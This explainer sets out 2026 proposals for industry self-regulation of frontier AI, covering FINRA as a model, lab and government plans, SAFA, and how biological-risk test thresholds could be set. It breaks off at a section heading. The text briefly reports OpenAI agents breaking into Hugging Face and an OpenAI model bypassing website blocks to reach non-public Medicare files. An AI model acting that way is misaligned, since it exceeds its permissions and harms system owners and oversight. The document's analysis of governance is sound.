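# Self-regulatory organisations for AI: can an industry body set safety rules credibly?

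## What a self-regulatory organisation is

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body through which an industry's firms write and enforce their own rules, sometimes under a government supervisor. The best-known examples come from American finance, where stock exchanges and associations of brokers have policed their own members under federal law since the 1930s. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing among the other fields where Congress has used the model.

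In 2026 the model became a serious proposal for the most capable AI systems. In July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Both men modelled their plans on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for US securities brokers. Mark Thomas, a Harvard-trained lawyer who advocates the idea, had also based his April proposal for an AI SRO on FINRA.

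### Rules, checks and penalties

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) writes rules for its members, checks whether they comply and punishes those that do not. Many bodies that resemble SROs do only some of these things.

A trade association represents an industry to governments and the public. It may publish a code of good practice, but a member that ignores the code usually risks little. The Frontier Model Forum is somewhere between a trade association and an SRO. In April 2026 its members included every major frontier lab (a company that develops frontier models, the most capable of their time) except Elon Musk's xAI. The labs use the forum to coordinate how they manage risk. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) calls it a "proto-SRO" because it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

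A technical standards body writes specifications, such as measurement methods, and leaves others to decide who must follow them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department, works this way. A private auditor checks a firm against rules someone else wrote. It can withhold a certificate but cannot fine the firm or shut it down.

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, even one as detailed as a regulator's rulebook. By April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had dropped a safety guarantee that covered its new releases. As Thomas reports, the company explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

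A government regulator does everything an SRO does, but different people control it. Its officials answer to a legislature or a president and work within civil-service pay scales and public rulemaking procedures. An SRO answers to its own board, on which members usually have seats, and its members fund it.

### From voluntary body to government agency

Government control over SROs varies. A voluntary SRO has no government supervisor, and firms may join or leave it. The American nuclear industry set one up, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are planning another for AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight.

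In a supervised SRO, a government agency (the supervisor) can approve, change or overturn the body's rules and penalties, and membership is usually compulsory. The standard case is FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Under direct regulation, there is no industry body between the agency and the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, writes safety rules for American reactors and inspects the plants itself. The nuclear industry also has a voluntary SRO, which makes it harder to say how well either the SRO or the regulator would do alone.

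A supervisor also needs the power to act itself when the SRO does not. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, wanted government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Thomas explains that the threat of government action has to be believable, because an SRO under no pressure does best for its members by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. Firms that expect the government to step in would rather draft the rules themselves.

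The balance of power between an SRO and its supervisor can shift. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces this change in finance. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the exchanges wide discretion, and the Maloney Act extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside them, whose association later became FINRA. Gaps in the industry's performance led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC more power over SRO rules and penalties. Cato's writers regard this as a gradual move towards federal administration under a private name, though they concede that part of the shift was justified.

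### How FINRA works

FINRA's authority begins with compulsory membership. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account) may not do most kinds of business unless it belongs to a registered securities association or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member. FINRA is the only such association open to ordinary brokers, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot switch to another. Established firms cannot simply shut out newcomers, because the U.S. Code obliges the association to admit any registered broker-dealer that the law does not disqualify. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports 3,184 member firms in 2025, down from 3,394 in 2021. About 630,000 individuals hold FINRA registrations.

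Members pay for the system. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) puts operating expenses at $1,224 million, about 10 percent below the 2025 budget, and operating revenue at $1,623 million. New projects and one-off costs bring planned spending to $1,458 million. Roughly two thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which rise with a firm's income, trading volume and number of registered staff. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and examinations. The operating budget equals about 16 cents per $100 that member firms earned in 2025.

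FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. But it budgets as though it will collect none, and under its principles it may not consider fines when setting staff pay. Both practices are meant to keep FINRA from punishing firms to fund itself.

FINRA reserves 11 of its board's 22 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for its chief executive. (Thomas gives the balance as 12 public governors to 10 industry governors, which is right only if the chief executive counts as a public governor.) Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other governors from its nominating committee's list.

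A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO, but can have had a career in the industry. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of the brokerage Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC's trading division. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large member firm.

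A new rule may start with a member firm, an investor, FINRA's staff or the SEC. FINRA says its staff research the proposal, estimate its economic effects and usually consult advisory committees, including those of small and large firms, before the board votes. The board can seek public comment first, typically for one to two months, or send the proposal straight to the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal and generally allows 21 days for comment.

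The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings, or at most 240 days with every extension. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have preferred a stricter one. If it misses its deadlines, the law treats the rule as approved. Changes to fees and to FINRA's reading of its existing rules take effect on filing, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

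The SEC can also change an SRO's rules on its own initiative. Congress gave it the power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely does so.

FINRA monitors trading and examines firms to check whether they comply. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) records 970 examinations of firms chosen by risk, enough to reach about three in ten members. It also records more than 6,500 for-cause examinations and investigations, which are prompted by a sign that something is wrong. FINRA passed 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

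When FINRA's enforcement department wants a formal penalty, it files a complaint with a separate office of hearing officers. A panel of three hears the case. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* explains that a FINRA employee chairs the panel and that the other two members come mainly from current and former industry people who have served on FINRA's committees. The panel can impose fines, suspensions or bars, and where feasible it can order repayment to customers. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 individuals, suspended 235 individuals and four firms, and expelled one firm.

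The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and doing so suspends the penalty. It can appeal next to the SEC and then to the federal courts. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically suspend the penalty, but FINRA filed a rule change in June 2025 that would stay certain expulsions, and the SEC (2025) published it for comment.

On review, the SEC can uphold a penalty, set it aside, or reduce one it finds excessive, but the U.S. Code does not give it the power to increase one that is too light. Appeals therefore protect brokers from harsh penalties but do little to protect the public when an SRO is too lenient. The SEC can respond to leniency in other ways, such as bringing its own case against a broker. If FINRA fails without good reason to enforce the rules, the SEC can also restrict its activities, remove its officers or directors, or revoke its registration.

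### Conflict of interest, capture and the dual mandate

A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when their own interest could bias a judgement they make on behalf of others. For example, a broker who judges a competitor on a FINRA panel has a conflict of interest even if the broker votes fairly.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. An SRO is clearly at risk because the firms are part of it from the start, but government agencies can be captured too. Thomas argues that technology companies already have enormous influence over AI policy through hidden lobbying, and that an SRO would at least move the bargaining into a public procedure. That is a fair point about current policymaking, though a public procedure can still produce weak rules.

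A dual mandate is a legal duty on one body both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. It writes a conflict of interest into the body's founding law, and even a public agency with no industry members can have one. The question has already come up for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department and is one candidate for supervisor. Thomas acknowledges that the department traditionally promotes industry.

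### Who tests a frontier model before release?

Much of FINRA's work relies on harm being repairable afterwards. In 2025, for example, it ordered $17.1 million in repayments. An AI body would address dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that act outside human control. Repayment orders are little use against these dangers, and a lab that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. Thomas concludes that checks have to happen before release. FINRA's closest equivalent is the qualification exam that people must pass before they may sell securities, but an exam for stockbrokers is far easier to write than a test for a capability that no earlier model had.

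The developer is the obvious tester, since only it knows in detail how it trained the model and how the model behaved during training. But it also loses customers every week that testing delays a launch. According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to that pressure by shortening its tests. An outside auditor has less reason to hurry, but it depends on the developer for access and on someone else to set the standard the model must meet.

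Government testers have no product to sell, but they have to recruit in a market where a first-rate AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, according to an estimate in Thomas. The US government also had no settled procedure in 2026. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

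An industry body could draw on the labs' own experts and pay them market salaries. It would also have far fewer members than FINRA, perhaps a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Those companies would help decide which models need testing and what counts as a pass, with billions of dollars at stake. Outsiders therefore need to know when to trust a safety rule written by the firms it binds.

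## The bodies proposed for AI in 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a plan for outside checks on frontier models, and the US Treasury worked on one of its own. Each plan gave the federal government a role. By the end of September, the three companies were preparing a body in which the government had no role, and President Donald Trump had accepted voluntary promises from the industry.

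The plans differ most on who can block a release. They also differ on who writes the rules, who pays, who tests the models and whether labs must submit to testing.

### OpenAI: a government evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published the first proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. The company asks Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, a permanent institution with its own legal powers and budget, so taxpayers would pay for the testing. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release.

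CAISI's staff would measure what a model can do, check its safeguards and recommend improvements, but they could not approve or block its release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. Every year, it would also hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following the law's safety requirements and its own safety framework, which sets out how it judges and limits dangers.

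OpenAI wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty. The SEC works under a similar rule when it reviews FINRA's proposals, but a missed deadline there lets through an unexamined rule rather than an unexamined AI model. Under OpenAI's proposal, if Congress cut CAISI's budget, it would also weaken the tests.

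The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that most of what the system needs does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments. Policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

### Anthropic: an agency that could block a release

Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each model above a certain size, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks.

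Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The tests concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could worsen any of these dangers.

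Each developer would write and follow its own safety framework, run its own tests and publish a risk report at least once every six months. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing. The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the most capable models and publish an opinion on whether the developer had judged the risks correctly.

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, they have a reason to pick lenient ones. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best of them to developers at random. It also suggests that evaluators could be funded by the government or a common industry fund, so that none depended on one lab.

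The framework is more cautious than the essay about letting an agency block releases. Anthropic offers this power as one of several options and says policymakers could begin with something lighter, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as an agency that could stop a release from its first day. The agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The framework does not require the agency to approve a model before release, whereas the FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers.

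Anthropic also proposes limits on the agency. One option would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk and let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator. Another would require it to seek every penalty in court. These limits would protect labs from political favouritism, which Anthropic had reason to fear after June's export controls on its models. They would also leave the agency unable to act if a developer and its evaluator both missed a danger that government experts had seen.

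The two companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on the same risks once a federal system is in place. Anthropic would keep the state rules unless the federal ones are at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework.

Under both plans, each lab writes many of the rules it must follow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear hazards. They would publish the scale within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight at large banks and nuclear plants.

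### Google: an industry body under a federal supervisor

In June, Google also published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Google names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors. The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google does not specify. The paper links to Thomas's April article on an SRO for AI.

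Google presents the idea as well-tried and lists precedents ranging from FINRA to state bar associations, but some fit badly. The American Medical Association, for example, is a voluntary professional society, and doctors get their licences from state medical boards.

Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. Google would initially accept a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times Anthropic's figure, although it considers computing power a poor measure of danger. The FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology would soon replace that threshold with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

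Members would have few obligations in the first stage. Each lab would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor could check once a year that the lab had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, a lab would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents. The lab could respond to their findings before they finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. A lab with a weak framework could pass all of these checks by following it.

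The FARO would later adopt its own technical standards, and independent auditors could check models against them. Google gives no date for this stage and names nobody who could stop a release. The supervisor would have an "ultimate veto" over the industry body, but Google does not extend it to individual models.

On 14 July, Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, made a more demanding proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body that tests the models themselves. It would develop the tests and, for national security risks, run them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Industry would provide most of the money, partly because large-scale testing needs a great deal of computing power.

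The body would set benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. Besides dangerous capabilities, the tests could look for signs of deception and for attempts by an AI agent to get around its safety guardrails. The body might update the tests every quarter.

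At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs. This is practical because the labs know their models best, but a company that has seen a test can train its model to pass it. Hassabis therefore wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests.

Labs would begin by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a lab could share a model much closer to release and still comply. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough or who would enforce the requirement. The labs would help develop the voluntary tests, although they have the most to lose if testing becomes compulsory.

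Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds details from an interview. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis hoped it would be working before the end of the year and said talks with the Trump administration had gone well.

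OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent".

### Altman's forum and the Treasury plan

Another proposal, which Altman set out in the *Financial Times*, is for an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. Axios compares the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

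That pressure would work on governments and companies that want American models, but it is harder to see how it would work on the labs that make them. Axios reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all proposed bodies able to limit access to systems they judge too dangerous. OpenAI's own blueprint, however, leaves every release decision to the developer.

The Treasury's plan grew out of that summer's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had needed two and a half weeks to negotiate the return of its models, and OpenAI had agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies complained that officials had overreacted.

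Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, and Trump had not yet seen it. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set the safety standards. The banks wanted to limit the cyberattacks that AI makes easier.

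Bloomberg's sources could not say which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC has long experience of supervising an SRO, but it is an odd choice because its expertise is in securities and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a listed company at the time.

### How the executive order stalled

Trump had already signed an order in June that set up a light, voluntary review system. During the summer the White House drafted another, which would have created a public-private body to regulate AI, but it never came into force. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarising The Information's reporting in the Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg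 of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both could be true, since the executives' objections may have swayed officials.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. 李 mentions no deadline and no penalty for failing to agree. Congress was moving slowly before the November elections. The labs therefore had permission to regulate themselves but saw little sign of the threat of government intervention that Thomas says makes an industry body write strict rules.

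They did face pressure from elsewhere. A group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In September researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind and issued public warnings, and Amodei called for slower development. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

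Two days earlier Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies then decided to set up a body, SAFA, on their own. It would launch at the end of 2026 at the earliest. Most of what is publicly known about SAFA comes from The Information's report of 24 September, which relies on unnamed sources, and from outlets that summarised that report.

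SAFA's planned tasks resemble a regulator's. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also decide what qualifications independent auditors need and set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier.

The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add further tests to its own. 李 reports that nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing. The division matters because CAISI is the only tester in the arrangement that does not depend on the labs for funding. If SAFA took over the hardest tests, the government would lose much of its independent information about the models.

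Membership was just as unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* that the standards would be voluntary. So a developer that reached the threshold could apparently decline to take part. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry for competitors with no say in its standards.

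The working group had considered several people to lead the proposed body, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. They had not formally approached everyone on the list.

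Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Both know how to test a frontier model. Christiano also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI, the government's own tester, which shows how hard it may be to find experts with no ties to the companies or CAISI.

Stan reports that the labs based SAFA on FINRA. The resemblance is limited, because SAFA as planned would have neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, and its founders had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. Bill Gates was among those who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

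The plan also fits poorly with what its founders had written a few months before. Hassabis had asked for a body under federal oversight and Anthropic for a government agency with enforcement powers. OpenAI's blueprint had left the final say over the rules to democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone". None of the three had to abandon those views to join SAFA, since a voluntary body can come first and a law later. But if SAFA worked, opponents of a law could argue that the industry already had safety under control.

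### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders would evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on the controls.

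The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

The commitment reaches further than SAFA in one respect, because Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Two signatories were the executives whose opposition reportedly helped stop the executive order. Their willingness to sign suggests that the commitment required less of them than a new regulator would have.

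It also relies heavily on each company's own staff and board. Duball notes that *The New York Times* had just reported on OpenAI staff who had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the newspaper, the company ignored them. A promise to empower such staff addresses the right problem, but outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept it unless the evaluators could publish their findings.

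Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress remained deadlocked, but the elections may change that. By November, Democrats were preparing bills on AI testing and liability that could follow their takeover of Congress in January.

### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November, Australia's government took a different course by announcing six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), companies would have to secure their models during development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and comply with standards as they change. A new regulator could impose significant penalties and would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

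The announcement came with a review of an incident in June, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files in a Medicare statistics portal. The government said the model had obtained no personal details. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents.

Several of the duties match what the American labs had offered to do voluntarily or had asked Congress to require, but a public body would punish companies that failed to perform them. Australia had not yet set the size of the penalties or a date for the legislation, and it controls access only to its own market. Even so, a duty to allow independent evaluations could produce evidence about models that Americans also use.

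### The proposals compared

SAFA and the Joint Commitment are the two American schemes that moved forward in the autumn. Both are voluntary, and neither is known to give an outsider the power to block a release. The plans that would create that power need a new law or a further government decision.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who tests | Compulsory? | Who can block a release |
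|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress and CAISI; each lab writes its own framework | Taxpayers; labs pay their auditors | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Only the developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Congress and an agency; each lab writes its own framework | Labs, a common fund or government | Labs and independent evaluators | Yes | A government agency, perhaps through the courts |
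| Google's FARO | Each lab at first, later the FARO under a supervisor | Industry | Labs at first, later outside auditors too | Yes for members; audits of models come later | Nobody named |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first in consultation with labs | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Voluntary at first, later yes | The body, once a pass is compulsory; enforcer not named |
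| Altman's forum | A US-led international forum | Not reported | Not reported | Pressure through access to models and markets | Not reported |
| Treasury plan | A regulator under the SEC, with AI and financial firms | Unclear | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFA | The founding labs, through SAFA | Not reported | Outside testers; SAFA's own role undecided | No | No known power |
| Joint Commitment | The White House and six companies | Not reported | Company staff and outside evaluators | No | Only the developer |
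| Australia's plan | Government | Not reported | Independent evaluators | Yes, once a law passes | Not reported; the regulator could impose penalties |

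## What a safety parameter is and how industry and government could set it together

The 2026 plans describe in some detail who would run safety tests but include far less about the results a model would need to pass. Neither Google nor Hassabis, for example, proposed a pass mark.

A pass mark is one part of a safety parameter, a stated value or rule that decides which models to test, how to test them, what counts as passing and what follows a failure. Writing a complete one takes five decisions:

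1. which models the rule covers
2. what the testers measure
3. how they run the test
4. what result passes
5. what happens when a model fails

How to run a test is mostly a technical question, and the people who build frontier models can answer it better than most officials. The pass mark and the consequences of failure determine how much danger the public faces, and technical experts have no special right to decide that. Coverage and measurement involve both technical questions and judgements about how much danger is acceptable.

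CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies in these fields commonly define how much risk is acceptable.

AI developers have so far set their own safety parameters, often vaguely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. But when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies, every developer scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which lets a company decide what those words mean after it has seen the test results.

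### A biological-risk test, step by step

Suppose a lab has just trained a new model, and officials worry it could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon.

The rule might cover every model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Thomas recommends for now. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, commonly by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would not cover it. A model of the same size trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and would be covered, though the two models would probably be about equally capable. A much smaller model trained on specialised biological data could be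 more dangerous than either, and the rule would not cover it.

A capability benchmark follows the danger more closely. For example, any model that scored above a set level on a biology exam would have to take the full test. But somebody must give the exam to models that the rule does not yet cover, and a developer that wants a low score can run it carelessly. One compromise is to use computing power to decide which models take the exam, and the exam to decide which take the full test. The small specialised model would still avoid testing unless a regulator could name individual models.

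The threshold also determines which companies pay for compliance and, in an SRO, which ones vote on the rules. Thomas has the supervisor set the threshold and the SRO advise, because established labs would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

Next, the testers have to decide what to measure. An exam on laboratory problems measures what the model knows and is cheap to repeat. A trial with human volunteers measures how much the model helps a beginner, which is closer to the actual worry. The testers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on, which tests what an ordinary user could get from the model, or turn them off, which tests what a thief who had stolen it could get.

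Biologists can choose good test tasks, but deciding which harms are worth testing for is a political matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former government AI officials and a policy researcher argue that the public would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

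Suppose the testers choose a trial with 200 volunteers who have no laboratory training. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Everyone plans a laboratory procedure with a harmless organism, and biologists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. Volunteers who get one afternoon and no advice on using the model will probably get less help from it than volunteers who get a month and a coach, so an AI lab could make its model look safer by running a short trial.

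Shared testing practice can limit such tricks. In July 2026 an international network of government testing institutes, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, completed its first guidance on evaluation, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing unit. But the science is still unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models outgrow benchmarks, that testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate may no longer fit a system that has changed since it was issued.

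Suppose 10 of the 100 volunteers without the model produce a workable plan, and 18 of the 100 with it do. The model has raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. If the rule allows a rise of up to 10 points, the model seems to pass.

With groups this small, though, the result is very uncertain. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 18. If the rule requires the lab to show with 95 percent confidence that the rise is below 10 points, the model fails. At the same success rates, the lab would need about 2,300 volunteers in each group for the model to pass.

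Setting the pass mark therefore requires two decisions about risk: how much extra danger to allow, and whether a lab should pass when the result is uncertain. A statistician can calculate the interval but cannot settle either question. A lab waiting to launch has a reason to prefer the lenient answer to both.

Even the 10-point figure needs justification from outside the trial. It depends on how many people are likely to try to make a weapon, how much harm a successful attempt would do, and how much the same abilities would help vaccine researchers.

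Finally, the rule has to cover what happens when a model fails the test. The lab might add safeguards and retest the model, release it only to vetted scientists, or shelve it. Thomas would leave lighter measures, such as extra testing for a borderline model, to the SRO, and keep large fines and the suspension of released models for the supervisor. Models used only inside a lab would also have to pass. A stricter rule makes sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall the copies if a later test finds a danger.

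The table sets out who might make each decision in this example.

| Decision | Industry control | Shared control | Government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Labs agree on a threshold | The supervisor sets it with advice from the SRO | Congress or an agency sets it |
| What to measure | Labs choose the harms and the tasks | Government names the harms; the SRO designs the tasks | An agency chooses both |
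| How to run the test | Labs' staff or testers they hire | SRO staff, with government laboratories for secret parts | Government laboratories |
| What passes | Labs or their industry body | Government sets the tolerable risk; the SRO proposes a score; the supervisor approves it | An agency sets the score |
| What follows a failure | The lab, or the industry body under its own rules | The SRO orders corrections; the supervisor can stop a release | An agency orders corrections or stops a release |

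Shared control can turn into industry control if the supervisor lacks expertise. Suppose Congress forbids models that give beginners "meaningful" help with biological weapons, and the SRO defines "meaningful" as a rise of more than 10 points, with uncertain results counted in the lab's favour. An official who cannot interpret the trial results will not notice how much this definition weakens the law.

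### Ways to share the decision

In the simplest division, government sets the goal and industry chooses the method. In the biological example, an agency would set the 10-point limit and the 95 percent confidence, and the SRO would choose the volunteers and the tasks. The SRO could then improve the test as models changed without reopening the argument about risk. This division works only if the goal is precise enough to measure, and for many AI dangers, such as deception by a model, there is no agreement yet on a good measure.

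The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a similar division, separating the specifications that define "safe" and "tested" from both the testing equipment and the evaluations. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, but not for writing the specifications.

#### Industry proposes and the supervisor approves

If an AI body drafted its own rules and submitted them to its supervisor for approval, as FINRA does, the labs' engineers would write the first version of every part, including the pass mark.

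The SEC's version would cause two problems. First, a full review can last 240 days, while Hassabis wants new tests every quarter. A rule could be out of date by the time the supervisor approved it.

The other is the standard of review. An AI supervisor that, like the SEC, had to approve any rule consistent with the law could be only as strict as its statute. If Congress required only "reasonable" testing, the supervisor might have to accept the lenient reading of the volunteer trial. It would have firmer grounds to refuse if the statute set a limit on tolerable risk or required the supervisor to set one.

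#### The supervisor orders a rule by a deadline

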